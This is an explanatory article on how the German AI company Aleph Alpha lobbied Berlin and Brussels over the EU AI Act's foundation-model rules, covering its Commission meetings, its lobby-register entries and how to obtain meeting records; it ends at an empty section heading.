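# Aleph Alpha's meetings with the European Commission and its lobbying on the AI Act's foundation-model rules

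## The company and the dispute over foundation models

Aleph Alpha, a German AI company from Heidelberg, was one of the few companies in Europe training their own large language models in 2023, when the European Union was negotiating what its AI Act should require of such companies. Lobbying watchdogs say that Aleph Alpha helped weaken those requirements in the last months of the talks, with the German government's support. This accusation combines three claims that each need separate evidence: that the company met the people shaping the rules, that it asked them for lighter rules, and that the text changed because it asked.

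The rules concerned foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021, and the European Parliament added it to its draft of the Act in 2023. The final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best-known example in 2023. Aleph Alpha's Luminous models were also foundation models, but far less known.

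### Aleph Alpha in 2023

Jonas Andrulis, formerly of Apple, and Samuel Weinbach, formerly of the consultancy Deloitte, founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. The company sold itself on "European values" such as transparency, autonomy and regulatory compliance, according to *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024). Its Luminous model family came out in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and handled text and images in five languages. By November 2023 the family had three models, with 13, 30 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to *HPE, SAP back $500M+ funding round for language model developer Aleph Alpha* (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

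After ChatGPT appeared, German politicians and investors wanted a domestic answer to it, and Aleph Alpha, a small German firm, became a national hope. The company's first investor, Ludwig Ensthaler, told Bergen that the attention "needed a target". The title of Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha Raises $500 Million for European OpenAI Rival* (2023) is typical of the coverage. Aleph Alpha had around 60 employees at the time of that funding round. It had projected sales of €5.9 million for 2023 but took in less than €1 million.

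On 6 November 2023 Aleph Alpha (2023) announced a total investment of "more than half a billion US Dollars". This figure is still wrongly repeated as the value of the shares investors bought. The lead investors were Bosch Ventures, the companies of Schwarz Group (the retailer that owns Lidl) and Ipai, which runs an AI business park in Heilbronn. The software company SAP and Hewlett Packard Enterprise also took part. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, stood beside Andrulis at the announcement.

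The company gave a breakdown only in July 2024. The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* has the figures:

| Part of the round | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | €300 million | 64% |
| Equity | €110 million | 23% |
| Order commitments | €60 million | 13% |
| Total | €470 million | 100% |

At the November 2023 exchange rate, €470 million was slightly more than $500 million, so the announced total was accurate, but less than a quarter of the money bought shares. The largest part was a ten-year research grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, which the billionaire behind Schwarz Group set up. Aleph Alpha told The Decoder that the grant came without conditions and went entirely to a new research subsidiary. Bergen, however, wrote that the arrangement tied the company's research to Schwarz Group.

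Later accounts fit the smaller equity figure. Aleph Alpha's *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, the group balance sheet in the German lobby register, lists a capital reserve of €142.8 million. German companies book most of what shareholders pay in to this reserve, and it covers every funding round since 2019. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, put Aleph Alpha's total venture funding at about $126 million. The two figures do not match exactly, but neither is consistent with half a billion in equity.

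### What became of the company

Around the start of September 2024, Aleph Alpha shifted its focus from the foundation models that had made it famous to PhariaAI, software that lets companies and public authorities run AI tools on models from any developer, including Aleph Alpha's competitors. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. But the company did not stop building models. In October 2026 the news agency dpa-AFX reported, in *Aleph Alpha* (2026), that the company had released Kolibri, a new model for public administration and industry.

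Aleph Alpha's business changed over the period covered by the record of its Brussels meetings, 2023 to 2025. In 2023 the company mainly made models. By 2025 it was also, and perhaps mainly, building products on them, so it had reason to care about the rules for both models and products.

On 24 July 2025 Aleph Alpha (2025) announced that Reto Spörri, who had run Lidl's online business, would join Andrulis as co-chief executive. By October Andrulis had given up the post, and Ilhan Scheer, formerly of Accenture, became the second co-chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Andrulis left the company in early 2026. By then Schwarz Group owned more than 20 percent of it.

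On 24 April 2026, Aleph Alpha and the Canadian AI developer Cohere announced a plan to combine. Their joint statement, *Sovereign AI for the World* (Schwarz Digits, 2026), included a promise of €500 million in financing from Schwarz Group. Both firms call the deal a merger, but according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026), a person familiar with it told the news site BetaKit that Cohere, the larger firm, was buying Aleph Alpha. The companies signed the agreement on 16 September 2026. The combined firm will carry Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg.

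When the companies signed the merger agreement, they still needed regulators' approval and expected to close the deal before the end of the year. On 29 October Cohere completed the first part of a funding round led by Schwarz Group, according to *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026). By early December there was no report that the merger had closed.

### How the EU makes a law

Three institutions make most EU laws, and a government such as Germany's belongs to only one of them.

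The European Commission is the EU's executive, and with few exceptions only it can propose EU laws. Each member state nominates one commissioner, but commissioners may not take instructions from any government. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president throughout the AI Act negotiations, is German but did not represent Germany on the Commission.

The Commission's proposal goes to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and to the Council, which is made up of national government ministers. Each drafts its own version, and the law passes only if both adopt the same text.

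Parliament and the Council usually negotiate the text of a law in trilogues, which are closed meetings with the Commission. Parliament sends the members in charge of the bill. The government holding the Council's six-month rotating presidency speaks for the whole Council; in the second half of 2023 that was Spain. The Commission offers drafts and compromises but has no vote on the result. Politicians settle the main disputes in political trilogues, and their expert staff work through the wording in technical ones.

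Germany therefore had no seat of its own in the negotiations. It influenced them through the mandate, the instructions that member governments agree on and the presidency must follow. If large states withdraw their support for a concession, the presidency has little left to offer Parliament.

Germany, France and Italy, which together resisted binding rules for foundation models in November 2023, were one government short of a veto in the Council. The Council normally needs 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, to adopt a law such as the AI Act. Blocking one takes at least four states with more than 35 percent of the population, and these three have about 47 percent. In practice, a Council presidency has good reason not to outvote the three most populous countries in the Union even if no fourth state joins them.

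A company that wanted to change Germany's position had to persuade the ministries in Berlin, which instruct the German diplomats in Brussels. The Commission's published meeting log covers only its own officials' meetings with lobbyists, so a company could have lobbied on the foundation-model rules without appearing in it. Meetings that do appear in the log are evidence of access to the Commission, which wrote the proposal and took part in the trilogues, but not of how Germany came to its position.

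### Duties for the maker or for those who apply the model

The Commission's original proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk, and the company that put it on the market had to test and document it. A foundation model fits badly into this scheme because it has no single purpose until somebody builds a product on it.

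In July 2024 Aleph Alpha announced that civil servants in the state of Baden-Württemberg would soon use its software to sort through documents and write emails. Bergen reported that one part of the system ran on Aleph Alpha's model and another on a model from Mistral, a French competitor. If software like this produces a made-up fact or treats some applicants unfairly, the fault may lie in the model, in the product built around it, or in the way an office uses it. The negotiators had to decide whether the law should also bind the company that trained the model, or only those who apply it to a particular task.

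Parliament wanted the AI Act to cover foundation models as well as their applications, so it wrote a new Article 28b with duties for the models' makers. Those who wanted to regulate only the applications argued that a maker cannot foresee the thousands of ways others will use its model. They also feared that the cost of complying would hurt European developers, which were already behind their American competitors.

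Two legal scholars answered both points on 7 December 2023, during the last trilogue, at a press briefing recorded in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023). Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford replied to the argument about foresight that if a technology has so many uses that nobody can estimate its risks, that is a reason to call it high-risk. A flaw in the model also passes into every product built on it. Wachter compared regulating the products instead of the model to fitting a filter in every household when the spring that supplies them is full of lead.

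Philipp Hacker of the European University Viadrina cited a study by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that estimated the cost of developing a top model at around €60 million and the cost of complying with rules like Parliament's at about one percent of that. Hacker argued that Aleph Alpha and Mistral could manage this too, because the rules mostly required what careful developers already did.

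One percent of €60 million is €600,000, which a company that can spend the €60 million can surely afford. Compliance is a heavier burden for smaller models, because some of the work costs about the same whatever the model's size and so takes a bigger share of a small budget. Both speakers favoured binding rules, and the panel included nobody from a company that trained models who could dispute the figures.

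A third option was to let the makers of foundation models regulate themselves. Hacker was critical of this. He said a company can abandon a voluntary commitment, as Twitter had done under Elon Musk, leaving the authorities with nothing to enforce.

By the time of the briefing, a compromise was in sight. Hacker expected it to follow a Spanish proposal of 28 November, which had two levels of duties. All makers would have to give information about their training data and respect copyright. Makers of the most powerful models would also have to manage risks, protect their models against attackers and have testers try to make them misbehave. A model's level would depend on the amount of computing used to train it. Spain had first suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, but Hacker thought this would probably exclude even GPT-4 and preferred 10^24. The final Act sets the threshold at 10^25.

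The two levels of duties make it harder to say who won. A developer could lose the argument over whether model makers should have any duties and still avoid the stricter ones if its own models stayed below the threshold.

### From proposal to law

The dispute came to a head in the week of Aleph Alpha's funding announcement, which was made on the Monday. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that negotiators met that Friday, 10 November 2023, for a technical trilogue on foundation models, and that Parliament's side walked out together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate. The timing alone does not connect the two events, but it shows how prominent the company was in Germany when the German government's position counted most.

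| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, with no specific rules for foundation models. |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position, a week after the release of ChatGPT. |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, including the new Article 28b. |
| 10 November 2023 | The technical trilogue on foundation models breaks down. |
| 6 December 2023 | The last political trilogue begins. |
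| 8 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political deal late in the evening. |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text. |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it. |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force. |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for makers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply. |

The deal of 8 December settled the principles but not the exact wording. Hacker expected technical meetings to continue until about 9 February 2024, with experts still adjusting individual articles and the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Lobbyists could therefore still try to influence the details after the deal was announced.

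## Finding and reading the Commission's published meetings

Three public databases should contain any published record of meetings between Aleph Alpha and the Commission. Organisations that lobby the EU institutions sign up in the EU Transparency Register, the watchdog website LobbyFacts archives the register's data, and the Commission meeting log lists officials' meetings with lobbyists. Web searches in early December 2026 found no entry for Aleph Alpha in any of them, but entries may still exist, because search engines often miss pages that a database generates on demand. The company's registration date, its declared spending and the number of its meetings from 2023 to 2025 are therefore still unknown, though searching the databases directly might answer these questions.

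### Looking up the company

A company's entry in the Transparency Register gives the date it registered, its own estimate of its annual spending on EU lobbying, and the number of people who do this work. The date is the most useful because, under a 2018 code of conduct, commissioners and their cabinets (their personal staff) may meet only registered lobbyists. If Aleph Alpha registered after 2023, a formal meeting with a commissioner in 2023 would have broken this rule. The spending figure is less helpful because it covers every subject a company lobbies on, not just the AI Act.

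The official register no longer shows old data, so 2023 figures are easier to find on LobbyFacts, which has records going back to February 2012. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which run the site, both accuse Aleph Alpha of weakening the AI Act, but the site's data are copies of the official records, including any mistakes.

The meeting log comes last, and each entry gives the date and place, the Commission official, the organisation and the subject. The most relevant entries are from between 14 June 2023, when Parliament adopted its position, and the political deal of 8 December. Entries from January and early February 2024 are also worth checking, since experts were still working on the wording. An entry that mentions the AI Act is better evidence than one about "digital policy", although foundation models could have come up in either meeting.

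A log entry for Aleph Alpha would not show who represented the company or whether Andrulis attended. The 2014 rules required only the organisation's name, and the current rules forbid publishing the names of people who attend on its behalf.

A search by name can also miss a meeting. Alexander Fanta, a journalist at Follow the Money, noticed that officials had logged a meeting with Meta on 6 November 2025 under the name of a solar company, REC Solar EMEA. The register gives each organisation an identification number, but searching by number would have missed this meeting too. The surest check is to read all the entries of the officials who worked on the AI Act.

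### Why 2023 and 2025 are not comparable

The Commission has published its meetings under two sets of rules. It adopted the first in November 2014, as Agence Europe's *Decisions on increasing meetings transparency* (2014) records. The second has applied since 1 January 2025. In it, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) covers commissioners and their cabinets, and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) covers senior civil servants.

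| | December 2014 to December 2024 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose meetings | Commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general (the heads of departments) | The same, plus all other managers down to heads of unit |
| What counts | Planned bilateral meetings on EU policy | Planned meetings on EU policy, whether bilateral or not |
| Details published | Date, place, official, organisation, subject | The same |
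| Minutes | Not required | Required and published |
| Deadline | Two weeks | Two weeks |

The old rules required about 400 officials to publish their meetings. Bion's *von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules* cites Daniel Freund, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that the new rules added some 1,100 more. This almost quadrupled the number of officials covered.

Suppose that Aleph Alpha met the same head of unit twice in 2023 and twice in 2025. Because the rules on publication changed between those years, the log would list only the 2025 meetings. A reader could wrongly conclude that the company became interested in Brussels only after the AI Act was finished.

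A fair comparison of 2023 and 2025 counts only meetings held by commissioners, cabinets and directors-general. The comparison is still imperfect because the old rules covered only bilateral meetings. A round table with several companies might have gone unrecorded in 2023 but should appear in 2025.

The same caution applies to totals for all lobbyists. Lobbyists had 5,813 disclosed meetings with the new Commission between the start of its term in December 2024 and 7 April 2025, according to Transparency International EU figures cited in Trindade Pereira (2025), *Who has the Commission had meetings with*. No equivalent figure exists for 2023, when most managers did not publish their meetings.

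Table.Media avoided most of this problem by counting only cabinet members' meetings. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026) summarises its finding that meetings with business peaked in 2025, while the share held with non-governmental organisations fell to 16 percent, from 22 percent in Ursula von der Leyen's first term. Cabinets had to publish their meetings in both periods, so the larger number of officials in the log cannot explain the peak.

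### What the log leaves out

The most important gap in the 2023 record is meetings held by officials below director-general. Directors and heads of unit, who run the teams that draft laws and support the Commission in trilogues, did not have to publish their meetings until 2025. Officials below head of unit still do not have to.

Both sets of rules exclude spontaneous meetings, so an unplanned phone call or a corridor conversation at a conference would not appear in the log. The Commission also does not log its officials' appearances at public events, because these are already public. Letters, e-mails and position papers do not count as meetings. For example, *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the company told the Commission's AI Office that it intended to sign the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code for makers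 of general-purpose AI models. The log need not record that message.

Companies can also reach the Commission through others. If a trade association raises Aleph Alpha's concerns, the entry carries the association's name. Likewise, an entry carries the investor's name if the concerns come through an investor such as SAP, which has its own business in Brussels. If the German government passes on a company's arguments, there is no entry, because meetings with national authorities are exempt. This exemption matters most here because the watchdogs argue that Aleph Alpha worked through the German government.

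The public record can also list meetings that never happened. A journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the Commission had no minutes for 15 meetings listed in the record. The Commission replied that two of them had never taken place. An entry is good evidence that a meeting happened, but a document from the meeting is better.

### How to request the minutes

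Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to documents that the EU institutions hold. A request can also cover documents about meetings missing from the log, such as a 2023 meeting with a head of unit, which nobody had to publish.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory made a request in July 2023, *Meetings on the AI Act* (Vranken 2023), that would serve as a model. He listed six meetings of Commissioner Margrethe Vestager or her cabinet by date and company, and requested minutes, agendas and notes, documents prepared for the meetings, and all correspondence, including attachments. Someone who doesn't know the dates can instead name a company, a department and a period, such as Aleph Alpha, DG Connect (the Commission's department for digital policy) and June to December 2023.

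The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request for documents and can extend this by another 15. It registered Vranken's request on 6 July, extended the deadline and sent about 20 documents on 9 August. They included papers from a meeting with OpenAI on 31 May, which Vranken had not asked for, but nothing on the 31 March meeting, which was on the list. Vranken pointed this out and received the missing minutes.

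Document requests sent to the Commission by e-mail must include a postal address, but those made through its online portal need not. This requirement delayed the request in Henning (2023), *Documents related to several meetings 22.-27.06*, by almost two weeks. Henning sent it on 18 July, but the Commission counted its deadline only from 31 July, once it had an address. It then missed even the extended deadline. Henning had asked about eight meetings that Vestager or her cabinet held within six days in June 2023, and eventually received minutes of six. For the other two, with Google and TikTok, the Commission released the companies' meeting requests but no minutes.

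An applicant who receives a refusal, or a document with passages blacked out, has 15 working days to ask the Commission to reconsider by filing a confirmatory application. One applicant did this after the Commission, to protect commercial interests, removed parts of a document about a meeting between the AI company Anthropic and Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG Connect. The exchange is on AsktheEU, a website for such requests, under the title *Meeting Director-General Vioala and Anthropic* (2024). After a second refusal, the applicant can complain to the Ombudsman or go to court.

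Some meetings from 2023 have no minutes. The Commission's secretary-general had recommended in 2021 that cabinets write them, but the Commission maintained that the recommendation was not legally binding. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s record keeping in relation to meetings* reports that, of the 15 disputed meetings, two had not taken place, six had minutes and seven had none. The Commission said that other documents recorded what those seven meetings were about. The Ombudsman accepted this and closed the case in November 2024.

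The 15 were problem cases that the journalist had picked from requests covering more than 100 meetings, so seven out of 15 is not the usual rate. The case does show that persistence can help. The Commission found three of the six sets of minutes only while preparing its answer to the Ombudsman, after twice telling the journalist that it had none.

Minutes of meetings since January 2025 should already be on the Commission's website, with the main points raised and each side's positions. Document requests are still useful for getting related documents. Fanta asked for e-mails and internal reports on meetings with Meta, Amazon and Apple whose minutes were already public. Another request, AsktheEU's *New rules regarding meetings*, obtained the Commission's instructions to staff on what counts as a meeting.

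### The watchdog's counts and the comparison with Mistral

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (November 2023) used the Commission's data to measure who had access during the AI Act negotiations. It counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year. Of these, 84 (87 percent) were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their cabinets, almost as many as all civil society groups had with senior officials. Meetings on AI peaked in June and July, just after Parliament had settled its position.

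In March 2024, however, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported that 78 percent of high-level meetings on AI in 2023 were with "corporate interests". It did not give the number of meetings or its method, so the reason for the lower figure is unknown, though two explanations are plausible.

The first is that the later figure covers more of the year. The first count came out in November, before the final negotiations, and its separate data on Parliament's meetings were collected on 12 October. If 11 meetings were added later, none of them with industry, the share would fall to 84 out of 108, or 78 percent. If half of the added meetings were with industry, it would take about 30 to produce the same drop.

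Alternatively, the organisation may have sorted the same meetings differently. "Corporate interests" may be a narrower category than "industry and trade associations". Moving eight of the 84 meetings out of the industry group would leave 76 out of 97, which is also 78 percent. Only the underlying list of meetings could show which explanation is right. By either figure, more than three quarters of the meetings were with business, but that share covers the whole industry and is not evidence about any one company.

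The March 2024 article is more informative about Mistral AI, which also opposed strict rules for foundation models. Mistral's representatives met Viola to discuss generative AI just over two months after the company was founded. The article dates the founding to April 2023, so the meeting took place that summer, early in the trilogues. As a director-general, Viola had to publish bilateral meetings even under the old rules, so any similar meeting with Aleph Alpha should also be in the log.

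Mistral still had access to commissioners two years later. In November 2025 Clément Pouré requested documents on three of its meetings that year: with Stéphane Séjourné on 21 March, Michael McGrath on 10 October and Ekaterina Zaharieva on 16 October. The Commission released papers including minutes of the Zaharieva meeting and a briefing for the McGrath meeting.

Neither of Corporate Europe Observatory's two publications mentions a meeting between Aleph Alpha and the Commission. The organisation had gone through the Commission's meetings on AI and was arguing that Aleph Alpha had privileged access, so it had good reason to mention any such meeting it knew of. But neither text lists all the meetings behind its percentage, and the 2023 data left out officials below director-general, so the omission is not enough to conclude that the company never met the Commission. The March 2024 article does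 attribute 12 meetings between June and November 2023 to Aleph Alpha, but these were with German ministers and state secretaries.

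## Tracing the company's lobbying in Berlin

The watchdogs' case against Aleph Alpha rests mostly on the company's contacts with the German government. LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, did the research, and Corporate Europe Observatory published the main findings in English.

### Twelve meetings and a cabinet retreat

Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries (the rank directly below minister) 12 times from June to November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Economy Minister Robert Habeck and Digital Minister Volker Wissing. In August the cabinet invited Andrulis to its retreat at Meseberg, a government guest house north of Berlin, where he met the whole government, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The group gives no dates or subjects for the 12 meetings, and it is unclear whether the retreat is one of them.

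LobbyControl also obtained some of the company's lobby papers, in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. The papers are better evidence than the meetings because they show what the company wanted from the government, not just that it had access.

LobbyControl concludes that the access changed the law. Its campaigner Felix Duffy said that it "led to a watering down of the rules", in a press release that Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) issued with LobbyControl and a French partner on 12 March. Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt (2024) wrote in LobbyControl's *EU-Lobbyreport 2024* that Aleph Alpha and Mistral had used their access to free themselves from regulation just in time. Neither text quotes an official who traces Germany's position to the company. LobbyControl bases its argument on the order of events: Aleph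 Alpha had access and made a request, and the government then took a similar position.

The watchdogs call this access "privileged", which also implies a comparison, but they don't count the government's meetings with others, such as SAP, Microsoft or consumer groups, in the same months. Twelve meetings may be unusually many for a company of about 60 people, or fairly normal for one in the news.

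According to the *EU-Lobbyreport*, senior Commission officials held 120 meetings on AI in 2023, 93 of them with companies and their associations. This is the 78 percent given in Corporate Europe Observatory's March 2024 article, so the drop from 87 percent came at least partly from counting the whole year.

### Where the data came from

LobbyControl first published its findings on 29 January 2024, in an article whose German title means "New documents show great closeness between Aleph Alpha and the federal government". A second article followed on 12 March. The later summaries do not make clear how LobbyControl got the documents and the list of meetings; Corporate Europe Observatory writes only that LobbyControl "obtained" the lobby papers.

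One usual way to get such material in Germany is to request documents under the federal freedom of information law, which anyone can do. FragDenStaat, a website for these requests, hosts economy ministry papers on an AI round table in April 2023, so the ministry probably released some of its files on the subject this way.

Members of the Bundestag can also ask the government in writing about its contacts with lobbyists. In reply to one general question about lobby contacts, the federal government (Bundesregierung) limited its answer to people at the top of the ministries and said that a complete count would take an unreasonable amount of work. LobbyControl's count also covers only ministers and state secretaries, so it may come from a similar reply, though this is a guess.

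Either way, 12 is a minimum, because the count leaves out any meetings Aleph Alpha had with civil servants below state secretary. Most of the civil servants who prepared Germany's instructions for the talks in Brussels ranked below that level. Until 2025, the Commission's log also left out meetings with lower-ranking officials.

### The company's entries in the German lobby register

The German lobby register is a second record, based on information from the company itself. It shows who lobbies the Bundestag and the federal government, on which subjects, and with how much staff and money, but it does not list meetings. Old versions of each entry stay online, so readers can compare them.

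Aleph Alpha registered on 17 August 2023, during the trilogues. The first version of its entry, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2023), lists the EU AI Act as a subject of its lobbying, along with the government's AI strategy and support for start-ups. The company itself thus confirmed that it lobbied on the Act in Berlin. According to *Umfrage Lobbyregister 2023* (2023), a presentation on the register, a duty to name specific legislation was still only part of a reform bill that summer, so Aleph Alpha seems to have disclosed this voluntarily.

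The first full-year figures, for 2023, are in Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2025). The 2025 figures are in Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2026).

| | Entry of 17 August 2023 | Entry of 19 March 2025 | Entry of 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the figures | None (first registration) | 2023 | 2025 |
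| Lobbying staff | 51 to 60 people | 0.35 full-time posts | 0.50 full-time posts |
| Lobbying costs | Not given | €30,001 to €40,000 | €50,001 to €60,000 |
| Named lobbyists | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AI Act | Named as a subject | One project, on the German implementing law | Two projects, on the implementing law and on applying the Act |

The first staff figure is almost certainly a mistake. Aleph Alpha had around 60 employees at the time, so it had probably entered its whole workforce, and the same entry names only five people who lobbied directly. The later figures instead convert the hours spent on lobbying into full-time posts. For 2023 this came to 0.35 posts, or less than two days of one person's work per week. The fall from the first figure to the later ones therefore does not mean that the company dismantled a large lobbying department.

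Other details also suggest that the company filled in the form carelessly. The first entry gives no costs, on the grounds that the company had not yet completed a financial year, although it had existed since 2019. The 2026 entry lists a project on the EU's data protection law, but its description is copied from the text about the AI Act. Small differences between entries therefore deserve little weight. The increase in costs is probably real, since they rose by at least a quarter and at most doubled between 2023 and 2025.

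Even accurate spending figures would not measure influence. Aleph Alpha declared at most €40,000 for a year in which it met the chancellor and attended a cabinet retreat. Meta declares €9 million a year for its lobbying in Brussels. An hour with a minister costs a company very little if the minister wants to meet its founder. The figures also exclude most of what others did on the company's behalf, such as lobbying by its trade associations, which have their own entries.

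The description of the work also changed. In 2023 the company reported only that its staff "informed" politicians and officials about technology. By March 2025 it reported that they also explained where rules needed to change and occasionally submitted written position papers, and that it used outside lobbyists as well as its own staff. The work itself may have changed, or the company may only have answered the reformed register's questions more fully.

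LobbyControl's count starts in June 2023, more than two months before Aleph Alpha registered, but this does not show that the company broke the law. In 2023, it had to register only if it lobbied regularly or on a lasting basis, lobbied commercially for others, or made more than 50 contacts within three months. The law also has exemptions. Without knowing when the meetings took place and who asked for them, nobody can tell when the company first had to register.

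### How the German position developed

At the end of October 2023, Habeck met his French and Italian counterparts and technology industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI. Afterwards he said, "We need an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI." Corporate Europe Observatory compared him to an industry spokesperson, but his statement is vague enough that a supporter of light binding duties for model makers could also have made it.

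The position became concrete in November. The technical trilogue broke down on the 10th, and on the 15th the government discussed the Act with the Bundestag's digital committee. A few days later the press reported on a joint paper in which Germany, France and Italy argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, because the risks lie in how people use it. Makers of foundation models would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. The three governments proposed no penalties at first but left open a system of sanctions for later.

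This was close to what Aleph Alpha had asked for, but model makers would still have had some duties because the codes of conduct would have been compulsory. The governments called this mandatory self-regulation.

The three governments got only part of what they wanted. Hacker, the legal scholar who spoke at the Science Media Center briefing on 7 December, described their stance as fundamental opposition to hard regulation. The deal reached on 8 December still imposed binding duties on all makers of general-purpose models. On 12 December, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed it. The company said recent changes were likely to prevent overregulation in some areas, but complained of undefined legal terms and called the requirements for models demanding.

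In January 2024, it was still in doubt whether Germany would vote for the text. KI Bundesverband (2024), a trade association of German AI companies that includes Aleph Alpha, reacted on 26 January "with some surprise". It disliked parts of the Act, especially the definition of AI, but asked whether letting it fail would do more damage. With European elections approaching, a delay could have left companies uncertain for months about how to use AI in their products.

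Wissing accepted the deal on 30 January. The same day, Clark (2024) reported in *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says* that Andrulis considered earlier drafts "much worse" but still expected high compliance costs. The member states' ambassadors approved the text that Friday.

The German government's hesitation in January suggests that it did not simply pass on the industry's wishes. The association of German AI companies was warning against the AI Act's failure while the government had yet to agree to it. Wissing's party, the liberal FDP, had its own reasons to be sceptical of new regulation, whatever Aleph Alpha said to him.

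### Fear of dependence on American models

The economy ministry (BMWK) was worried about American dominance before the first of the 12 meetings. BMWK's *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), a briefing of 18 April, prepared two of its state secretaries for a video call with companies. It states that 73 percent of large AI models since 2017 had come from the United States and 15 percent from China. It also contrasts Microsoft's $10 billion investment with the €28 million in venture capital behind Aleph Alpha.

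The officials feared that German companies would have to send sensitive data to American suppliers and find it hard to switch, and that skilled people might leave the country. They named Aleph Alpha's Luminous as one of the relatively successful German models. A second BMWK paper on the same call recommended inviting ten large listed companies and a few start-ups, including Aleph Alpha. An internal memo from that month, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, advised the ministry to make itself "visible" in AI because the media were covering the subject so widely.

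The ministry thus had its own reasons to seek out Aleph Alpha, and the government may have initiated some of the later meetings. The Bundestag's digital committee shared the ministry's worry. For a hearing on 24 May, it asked how Germany could avoid becoming completely dependent on foreign models, according to *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, Andrulis's written answers to the committee.

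Fear of dependence explains why the government wanted to protect a German developer, but not why it chose to do so by opposing binding rules for models. If it feared American dominance, it could just as well have wanted strict duties for the largest models, which were American. The April briefing is about persuading companies to invest, and it mentions the AI Act only once, in passing. The officials wrote that without German models, Germany would have less influence over how models met regulatory requirements. They did not describe the Act as a threat to Aleph Alpha.

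In December 2022 Germany supported the Council's version of the Act, which would have allowed the Commission to apply some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI later. By November 2023 it wanted codes of conduct instead. Aleph Alpha lobbied between those dates, but the boom after ChatGPT's release and Parliament's much more detailed Article 28b came in the same period and could also explain the change. The government also didn't need Aleph Alpha to suggest regulating applications, because the Commission's original 2021 proposal had already classified AI systems by their use.

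### France and Mistral

France also had a company to protect, Mistral. It had only 22 employees, but its lobbyist, Cédric O, had been the French state secretary for digital affairs. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, both sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that the head of state had announced a policy based on something Polu had said the week before.

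No comparable statement about Aleph Alpha has come to light in Germany. Polu's remark is only one founder's impression, and it concerns a French announcement, not the wording of the AI Act. Still, it is more direct evidence than a list of meetings, because someone who was there links a conversation to a decision.

Berlin may have adopted some of the French position to keep a common front with Paris, or the two governments may have reached similar views separately and joined forces because neither could block the Act alone. If Berlin was following Paris, Mistral may have influenced the German position more than Aleph Alpha did. But Germany could have refused to join France, so French pressure does not rule out a role for Aleph Alpha.

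Some of the pressure came from larger companies. An open letter against the Act drew signatures from 150 European companies. O started it with René Obermann, the German chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the investment fund La Famiglia. The German government would have known of these objections even if it had never met Andrulis.

### The trade associations

Aleph Alpha belongs to Bitkom, the main association of Germany's digital industry, and to KI Bundesverband. All three of its register entries in the table list both memberships. Bitkom's position paper *AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on General Purpose AI, Foundation Models & Generative AI* addresses the disputed rules. Bitkom also represents the German subsidiaries of large American technology companies, so its positions may differ from Aleph Alpha's.

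KI Bundesverband, an association to which Aleph Alpha belongs, also contributed to the ministry's fear of dependence. The figures of 73 and 15 percent in the April briefing come from a study that the association had presented and the ministry had helped to fund. The association was also due to give the opening talk on the video call. The ministry's worry predated the 12 meetings, but it was not independent of lobbying, because the association had supplied much of the evidence for it.

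The ministries' drafts would best separate these influences. A freedom of information request could ask for the instructions on foundation models that Berlin sent to its diplomats in Brussels between April and November 2023. If the demand to regulate only applications already appeared in them in the spring, the later meetings cannot have produced it. If it first appeared soon after a meeting with Aleph Alpha, in wording close to the company's papers, LobbyControl's case would be much stronger.

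## Comparing the company's requests with the final law

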